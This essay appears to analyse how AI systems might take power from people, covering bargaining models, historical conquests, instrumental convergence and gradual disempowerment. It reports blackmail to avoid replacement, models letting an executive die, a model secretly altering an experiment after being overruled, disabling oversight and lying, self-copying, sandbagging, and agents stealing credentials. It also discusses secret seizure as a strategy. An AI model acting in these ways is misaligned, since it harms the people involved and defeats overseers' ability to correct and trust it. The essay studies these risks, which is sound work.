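Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Language models have since come close to the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. In the 2026 persuasion contest, AI got people to give more to charity than human canvassers did, but the sacrifice was only a few pence.

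The best reply is that people may give AI systems power because the systems are useful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Electricity also took decades to spread through factories, but unlike electricity, an AI agent with a bank account can hire people. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against a sudden takeover by a system that has only its intelligence, but a weaker one against a takeover by a system that already runs the warehouses. They don't claim to know what will follow the period they describe.

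### Rivals that might balance or combine

Other AI systems and governments might stop a system that ordinary people couldn't. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own territory or send soldiers there. It can't easily do either abroad, and Karnofsky suggests that some government might protect AI systems in exchange for their help.

He accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but thinks it fails if the systems share goals that differ from humanity's and are willing to coordinate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, but all were OpenAI's, so the incident shows little about how systems with different makers and goals would treat each other. Two such systems might divide what they took from people, or one might side with people against the other.

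People could also use trustworthy systems to police the rest. A reader commenting on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* pointed out that this requires every sufficiently capable system that anyone builds either to have acceptable goals or to meet existing systems able to stop it. Whether they could stop it depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence.

States have often united against a rival that threatened to dominate them, though not always in time. Defeating Napoleon took a series of coalitions over more than a decade, and in 1812 Austria and Prussia sent troops to fight on his side. A balance among strong powers also does not necessarily protect anyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African ruler present. AI systems that kept one another in check might likewise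 leave people with very little control.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a system might not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1515. Kokotajlo thinks these conquerors had somewhat better weapons and, above all, more experience of this kind of conquest than their opponents.

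Critics answered that disease was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas, where smallpox killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population before the final siege. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced a society's strength by more than about 90 per cent, so a small force that could take a region 10,000 times its size during an epidemic could still take one 1,000 times its size without one. But a society that loses nine people in ten may also lose its chain of command, which would leave it with much less than a tenth of its strength. Afonso's conquests are better evidence for Kokotajlo, because disease didn't help him and his opponents had similar weapons. However, he gained a set of chokepoints, which let Portugal make merchants pay for safe passage between the ports, but Portugal didn't rule the interior of India.

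Local allies matter even more to the comparison. Kokotajlo estimates that they made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, killing hundreds of his men, he survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. They could have defeated him by joining the Aztecs instead, so he had no decisive advantage. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were important. Applying this to AI, he imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

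The Spaniards still needed local people after they had won. The Tlaxcalans received privileges for their help, including considerable self-government, and kept many of them for centuries. In the Andes, the Spanish authorities drafted villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí from the 1570s until 1812. The mines depended on these workers, many of whom could escape the draft only by leaving their villages for good.

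## Whether the system would offer terms or simply act

The Spaniards needed the villagers who dug silver at Potosí as much as they had needed the Tlaxcalans, but they bargained only with the Tlaxcalans, who could have joined the other side. A computer that needed people might offer them terms or take what it wanted without asking. Political scientists have studied how states make the same choice, mostly with a simple model of bargaining.

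### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries fight when both sides know beforehand that war will destroy lives and property. If they could foresee that a war would leave one of them holding two thirds of a province, both would gain by drawing the border there at once. Even when they can't foresee the result, some division should suit both of them better than the gamble of fighting. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from making a deal, not just that a country had something to gain from fighting.

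Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Suppose the two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, the fight destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. On average the AI gets *p*(1 − *d*) and humans get (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Neither side will accept less than that in a deal, so humans can get anything between

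(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) and 1 − *p*(1 − *d*)

This is the bargaining range. Its width is always *d*, the amount a fight would destroy, because the two sides can divide that amount if they don't fight.

If the sides are evenly matched and a fight would destroy a fifth of the pot, humans get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot. If the AI is 99 per cent sure to win and a fight would destroy only 1 per cent, they get between about 0.010 and 0.020. As *p* approaches 1, the lower end of the range falls to zero and the upper end falls to *d*, so an AI that is almost certain to win never has to leave humans much more than the share a fight would destroy. If the AI can make one final offer and refuse to discuss it, humans get only the lower end.

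The range is wider if people's cooperation is worth something to the AI. Suppose working with people adds *c* to the total, and a fight would end the cooperation. The AI would then leave humans as much as 1 + *c* − *p*(1 − *d*). The lower end stays the same, because cooperation doesn't improve what people could win by fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by a fight | Added by cooperation | Least humans would accept | Most the AI would leave them |
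|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.120 |

Potosí shows why *c* may be much smaller than the value of people's work. If the AI could win a fight and then force people to work, it would lose little of that work by fighting.

A deal within the range may also leave people far worse off than they are today. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) compares what people would get from a peaceful bargain with what they had before AI. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that fifth only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Once it can do everything without them, they keep the fifth only if they could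 destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that people lose both kinds of leverage as AI becomes more capable.

Even two per cent of the world's resources would support people as well as all of them do now if AI made that share fifty times as productive. But that would take time, and farms alone now cover about a third of the world's land. If people had to give up most of their land next year, the growth would come too late to support them.

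Goldstein limits the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger systems to people who step on ant-hills, since the stronger side loses less in a fight as the gap in power grows. The second row of the table is already close to that extreme. The model also treats humanity as one party, although nobody could sign a deal on its behalf. An AI might therefore offer good terms to one company or government, as Cortés did to the Tlaxcalans, and none to anyone else.

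### Why a good deal may fail

The two sides may disagree about who is stronger. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the pot, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while people put it at 30 per cent. The AI will want at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pot, and people will want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide. If *d* is the share a fight would destroy, such optimism on both sides makes a deal impossible when the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which here is 25 percentage points. If a fight would destroy only 1 per cent of the pot, a gap of just over one point is enough to prevent a deal.

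Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a conflict. They have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory. People who regard AI as a mere tool may put their own chance at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate. The two sides could share information to settle the disagreement, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Proving a strength can also remove it, because an AI that demonstrated how it could switch off a power grid would show the engineers which flaw to fix.

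Even if both sides agree about everything, they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose people and an AI divide a pot of 1 in each of two rounds. A fight in the first round settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of each pot. People have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second round, because the AI will have improved by then. If they fight now, they get on average

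2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.28

If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole pot, worth 1, in the first round. In the second, the AI can set the terms and has to offer them only what they would get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, less than the 1.28 they can expect from attacking at once. Even if they got the best possible terms in the second round, 0.28, peace would only equal attacking at once.

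Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which the AI promised people 0.9 in the first round and 0.6 in the second. People would get 1.5 in total and the AI would get 0.5, more than the 0.32 it can expect from fighting now. But in the second round, the AI could expect 0.72 from a fight, more than the 0.4 it had agreed to take. People can work this out in advance, so they have no reason to believe the promise.

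If people's chance of winning today is 60 per cent, fighting is worth 0.96 to them. Peace could be worth as much as 1.08, so they will keep the peace if the AI gives them at least 0.88 of the first pot. With these numbers, people will fight if their chance of winning today is above 67.5 per cent, because they would lose too much by waiting. A smaller decline in their chance of winning would also make peace possible. If it fell from 80 to 50 per cent instead of to 10, peace could be worth as much as 1.4, which explains why Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities.

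Some deals would change the balance of power between people and AI. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right for AI systems to improve themselves. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people who let an AI improve itself a little would become a little weaker relative to it. This leaves little room for compromise on either.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Any sacrifice the United States made to prove its good intentions might look small compared with what it could gain by exploiting its lead. Other countries might also doubt that those intentions would last once it had so much power. An AI system that promised restraint would face the same doubts. Developers can also retrain or replace the system, so even if its promise were honest, a later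 version might not keep it.

An AI couldn't fully rely on people's promises either, since governments change and companies go bankrupt. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the standoff as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI stands to gain by seizing control, the only stable outcome is that both sides attack. Otherwise, peace is also stable, but each side will still attack if it expects the other to. An AI has more to gain by fighting if it expects people to shut it down, so people's fear of an AI could make it more likely to fight.

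If a fight began, both sides might still want to limit it. States have done this partly by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a river or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would share few of these, because an AI may have no cities or civilians and its data centres may stand in human cities. He borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that enemies could publish price lists for the damage they do. A list might, for example, match each human city with a computing cluster.

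### Offers, threats and faits accomplis

A system could offer people something if they agree, or threaten them with something worse if they refuse. It could also present them with a fait accompli, taking what it wants first so that they can only accept the loss or fight to reverse it. For example, a system that needs to keep running to reach its goal could offer to do useful work, threaten a blackout, or copy itself to other machines before anyone knows there is a dispute.

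An offer or threat would warn people that the system has aims of its own and show them something of what it can do, and they might still have time to cut its power. The fictional Colossus could risk making demands because it already controlled nuclear missiles, while Asimov's Machines kept their plans secret. A system that is weak now but expects to be strong later has the strongest reason to act secretly instead of offering terms, because people who knew its prospects would have the most reason to attack it.

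States that gain territory usually seize it without first demanding it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that, between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times and won it through public threats only 13 times. These counts leave out failed attempts, so they don't show that faits accomplis succeed more often than threats. They also leave out private threats.

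Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, uses data on 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports his finding that since 1945 states have more often seized small areas and then tried to avoid war. The bargaining model shows why this can work. If an AI had only a 10 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the pot, people who fought would keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the pot on average. They would do better to accept any seizure smaller than 0.28. But the side that seizes has to guess how much the other will tolerate. Argentina guessed wrong in 1982, when it took the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet to take them back.

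The agents that broke into Hugging Face went after the test answers without asking anyone for them. Everyone notices when a state seizes an island, so a state usually has to keep a seizure small to avoid a response. But people may not notice for some time that an AI has taken passwords or computing power, so it could avoid a response by keeping the seizure hidden. An AI can't seize everything it needs this way, however. To get a technician to replace a pump or an official to sign a permit, it has to persuade, pay, deceive or threaten them.

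### The blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would threaten someone to avoid being replaced. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. It learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left it two real options, to accept being replaced or to try blackmail. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

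Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. These rates come from a text-only version of the test, according to The Decoder. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, blackmailed only in an adapted scenario, in 12 per cent of runs. In a more extreme test, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

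The set-up was highly artificial, as Anthropic stressed. It forced the models to choose between failing and doing harm, while a real workplace usually offers other options. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

Small changes to the scenario can make models coerce people much less often. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran 3,000 trials on four models, changing only how the instructions described the model's relationship with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion fell from 41.5 to 19.0 per cent, and the other models coerced people too rarely for a comparison. Hryszko also cites an experiment by Gomez (2025) in which blackmail fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent when ten models had a way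 to take their concerns to an outside body. This suggests that many of the threats came from models that had no better way to object, though two models sometimes used private information against people even when nothing threatened the models or their goals.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace earlier models' blackmail to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Claude seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. Training it on similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included an explanation of the assistant's values, misconduct fell to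 about 3 per cent.

A perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like these and found that it almost never blackmailed, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario with models from several companies, and the models either refused or their answers broke off before they had decided. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found other failures in simulations of newer models. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, was overruled, and secretly altered it because open resistance would have alerted the staff.

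AI agents have made at least one real attempt to pressure someone. In February 2026, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to make him reverse his decision.

The blackmail tests show that models could find a person's secret and use it to threaten them without being told to. The tests can't show whether a system would rather threaten people or act secretly, because the researchers gave the models no way to save themselves quietly. Gemini's secret change to the experiment is better evidence on that point, but it comes from a single scenario that the researchers searched for.

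### Whether an AI would trade with people

An AI might also get what it needs by trading. According to a well-known argument in economics, even a system that is better than people at everything could gain from trading with them. Suppose that in an hour an AI's robot can inspect ten pipes or assemble 100 circuit boards, while a person can inspect one pipe or assemble one board. For each pipe it inspects, the robot gives up assembling ten boards, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five boards per inspection, both gain. The person has a comparative advantage in inspecting pipes despite being ten times slower at it. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that comparative advantage could leave most people with well-paid jobs as long as the amount of AI is limited.

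People can talk to AI systems and make agreements with them, so the fact that people don't trade with ants, which sceptics often cite, is a poor reason to expect no trade with AI. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that the main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't talk to them. If people could, ants could do plenty of useful work, such as carrying glue into narrow cracks, and people would gladly give them food to stay out of the kitchen.

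Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, rejects the wider argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than each side working alone, but not that it is better than killing the other side and taking its land. Nor does it guarantee that people can live on their wages. In the example, an hour of human work saves the robot six minutes. If the land and energy that keep a person alive for an hour could run the robot for longer than six minutes, the AI would gain by taking them. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but most horses' work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

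Smith grants that if an AI's owners could turn energy directly into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI. The disagreement is mostly about whether something other than land and energy, such as a shortage of chips, will keep AI scarce.

Another reply is that an AI with no use for people would also have little reason to hurt them. Mohseni attributes this view to Matthew Barnett, who has argued that conflict with AI is less likely than a settlement. Yudkowsky considers a similar hope, that a very powerful AI would leave people their sunlight because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing it. He answers that a billionaire doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, even though he would never miss it. An AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to accept even a small loss for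 their sake. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that complete indifference, since even slight concern for people might be enough for the AI to spare them the sunlight.

### Legal rights and deals for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue for encouraging trade by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI without these rights can't keep what it earns or hold anyone to a promise, so it has little to lose by fighting. People who realise this have a reason to shut it down first, even though both sides would be better off at peace. If the AI had these rights, the two sides could begin with small deals, in which neither would lose much if the other cheated. As they came to expect more of these deals, they would have more to lose by fighting.

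The proposal would be less useful to people facing a much stronger system. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). The proposal could even help a weaker system become that capable. An AI allowed to own property can buy computing power and pay people to run it, so a deal meant to keep the peace might cause the kind of shift in power that makes peace hard to keep. Limits on what an AI could buy would reduce this risk but would also make the rights less valuable to it.

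Courts also need a way to make the parties obey. A company can count on the police to enforce a contract against a customer, but not against a system that the police can't stop. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AIs might respect human property anyway, because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. People could then live on what they own after their work lost its value. This is possible, but groups have often kept agreements with each other while ignoring the claims of outsiders, as the European powers did in Africa after the Berlin Conference.

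Companies have already tried smaller deals. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep copies of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A system that cares about survival has less reason to resist retirement if retirement isn't permanent. The promise gives a system that cares about a task less reason to accept retirement, because a stored copy can't work on the task.

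The system also has to find any such offer believable. Developers routinely test models in invented companies with invented emails, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus money to openly object to a training plan instead of pretending to accept it. They then gave the money to charities, as the model had asked.

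## The argument that humans would lose control to AI systems

Developers make offers like this because a system might want something they don't. The best-known argument about advanced AI holds that some systems will, and that people will lose control to them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in steps so that critics could say which one they reject, and the philosopher Leonard Dung has since published a similar version. Shortened and combined, it runs:

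1. People will build AI systems that are good at pursuing goals and understand what power would do for them.
2. Some of these systems will be misaligned.
3. Control over people and resources is useful for most goals, so some misaligned systems will try to get it.
4. Some of the systems that try will be able to get it.
5. People won't correct them in time.

If all five are true, humans lose control of AI. Carlsmith asks how likely this is by 2070, while Dung argues that it will happen by 2100. Dung's argument has no separate step for correction. He calls a system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, which excludes any system that people could stop. His last step is therefore true almost by definition, but his first premise, that people will be able to build such a system, is much harder to establish.

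### Building capable agents

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help them. In 2021 he thought companies might not need such systems, because many specialised tools that don't plan could do the same work.

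That doubt has mostly gone. As of late 2026, AI systems out-argue debating champions and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and companies compete to sell AI agents. People could still decide to stop, much as governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Dung thinks AI is harder to limit because, unlike a bomb programme, it is profitable and hard to spot, its methods spread and its hardware keeps getting cheaper. For now, though, the most capable models also need huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

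### Misaligned goals

Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a stand-in for it. Carlsmith describes a program that was trained to race a boat with rewards for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

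Engineers usually notice such faults and fix them, but Dung points out that they can't if the first serious failure leaves people unable to fix anything. A system with bad goals would also have a reason to hide them during tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

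In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be bad enough for humans to lose control. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires systems that would accept humanity's loss of control to reach their goals. The known examples of misalignment are far less severe, and many come from very simple programs. Language models also understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible reasons.

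Dung answers this kind of objection by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. An AI could write excellent papers on ethics without acting on them. The blackmail tests lend this some support, since the models that threatened people could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. But later training almost eliminated blackmail in those tests, so developers can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge, at least in situations like those used in training.

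### Why control is useful for most goals

Not every misaligned system seeks power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs a power grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This AI does harm, but engineers can switch it off and repair it. It would be much more dangerous if it tried to stop them.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. It is called instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee can't do it while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, computing power and information also help with most goals. OpenAI saw a small case of this when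 it trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to take the boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the idea in 2021, which Thorstad explains. In their model, an agent moves between a fixed number of states and receives a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

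Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. The number *γ*, which is less than 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step the agent has to wait. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well at many different goals.

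Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer. They also proved that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose an agent can let people switch it off, or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. Each of the four outcomes comes top in a quarter of the possible rankings, so staying on is best in three quarters of them. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 per cent.

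The proof assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice for its goal. It also gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards to the states, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they succeed in training an agent to accept being off, it has one of the 6 rankings, and it doesn't matter that the other 18 outnumber them. The theorem also doesn't show that agents would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

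Thorstad thinks writers on AI often treat three claims as one: that power may be useful for most goals, that agents may seek it, and that they may seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem supports the claim that power is useful, but it gives much less support to the claim that agents would take power however much that harmed everyone else.

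The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that it would lean towards keeping its desires and its options, but found no guarantee that it would keep them. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with.

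Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results. He proves that an agent whose goals are unknown is at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one. But real choices often involve two kinds of power, neither of which is simply greater. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves each of the others at a sixth.

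| What the agent likes | Chance of a liked outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please will take the veto and one that is hard to please will take the boost, so knowing that an agent seeks power isn't enough to predict which it will choose. Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that power would let it get almost anything it wanted. Instrumental convergence predicts little in a crowded world where nobody can get that much power and trying is risky. Whether a system would try to take control therefore depends partly on whether it could succeed.

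Carlsmith says people behave in much the same way. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't hungry for power, but a weaker one to Thorstad, because picking up the cheque doesn't hurt anyone.

### Getting control and being stopped

A system that tried to take control today would still need people to supply and repair its hardware. Carlsmith's argument allows for many systems with different goals each taking some control until people have almost none left, so it doesn't require one system to overcome this dependence alone or to gain a decisive advantage. But such systems might also keep one another in check.

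Carlsmith expects people to catch many failures. AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and people would respond with recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. People have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after serious accidents, and scientists have not gone ahead with human cloning.

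Such corrections could come too late if AI improved very quickly, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research. They could also fail because a company that insists on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, if the safe system is slower or less capable than a risky one. And people can correct only the failures they notice. Dung points out that an AI clever enough to do enormous damage may also be clever enough to wait until it is confident of success.

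People's long record of fixing visible mistakes is weak evidence that they could correct systems that are hiding their aims, though none of this shows that they would fail.

### Multiplying the steps

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true, and then multiplied the probabilities. In the last row, an existential catastrophe is one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

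| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true (per cent) | Product so far (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 | 65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40 | 21 |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 14 |
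| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 | 5.4 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Treating the first two premises as settled now and keeping his other numbers also gives about 10 per cent. He warned against taking any of these figures too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

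Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common mistake in such estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. Giving every step 80 per cent yields 26 per cent with six steps and 7 per cent with twelve. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each, or roughly 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination.

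Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine that they have. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, people would evidently have failed to prevent or contain several serious problems. Someone who gives the next step the same probability as they would today will underestimate the risk. The product is also only a lower limit, because people could lose control in ways that don't fit all six premises.

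Using fewer steps, however, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a poor check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

The early signs of dangerous abilities that Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 came mostly from laboratory tests. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own software to a new server. But models couldn't reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

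Part of this assessment soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to obstacles, but in July, OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for days despite thousands of failed actions. The attack didn't show that agents could keep their access against people trying to remove them, so the judgement that AI couldn't yet cause a loss of control has held up better than the claims about long tasks and obstacles.

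Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a system's abilities from its propensity to use them against people's wishes, and from the access that people give it. The 2026 break-ins provide evidence on propensity because no one had told the agents to attack real organisations, though the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set in tests.

It is somewhat reassuring that none of the agents seems to have had a lasting goal, and that stolen passwords are no longer useful for passing a test once it ends. The newest of the three Anthropic models also stopped when it identified its target as real, which fits Thorstad's view that more capable models may be better at recognising which methods are unacceptable.

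Instrumental convergence is the claim that power is useful for ordinary goals, so it applies even to AI systems that have no ambitions of their own. OpenAI's agents took passwords and used other people's accounts because doing so helped with an ordinary task. A system that had to keep a company's profits growing for years would have more reason to hold on to what it took. The agents' break-ins support the claim, but they are poor evidence that an AI system would try to rule anyone.

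### Losing control without a seizure

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, which comes from relying too much on AI, and distinguish it from active loss, in which AI systems undermine people's control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Cultures needed living people to spread their ideas, so those that harmed their members too badly tended to die out. If AI can do all this better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still thrive, and those that keep relying on people lose ground to competitors that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they can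 then lose it in others. For example, people who no longer earn much have less influence over the state, so they find it harder to make the state protect their incomes.

Imagine a city whose planning office starts using AI to draft its decisions on building permits. The drafts are good and arrive in minutes, so the staff begin to sign them without much checking. When the city needs to save money, it cuts most of the staff. It can't easily go back to slow decisions, because companies would build in the next city instead.

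Meanwhile, automation reduces the residents' wages, and most of the city's tax revenue now comes from data centres and automated factories. When residents and factories want the same land or water, the council loses more money by refusing the factories than by refusing the residents. Residents read AI summaries of the council's plans, and their AI assistants write the objections, which the council's AI answers. After some years, people think that letting a human decide where a bridge should go is as reckless as letting an amateur perform surgery.

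The city still holds elections, and the council can still legally switch the system off. But nobody on the staff knows how to do the system's work, and the companies that pay most of the taxes would leave if it were switched off. Residents could have reversed the change at any point, but doing so became harder each year. They may have had good reasons for every step, since the early drafts were better than what the staff had produced.

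Similarly, governments that live on oil money and don't need their citizens' taxes often respond less to what their citizens want. Norway, which had a well-established democracy before it found oil, is an exception. Institutions that people build while they have bargaining power may therefore keep protecting them after that power is gone.

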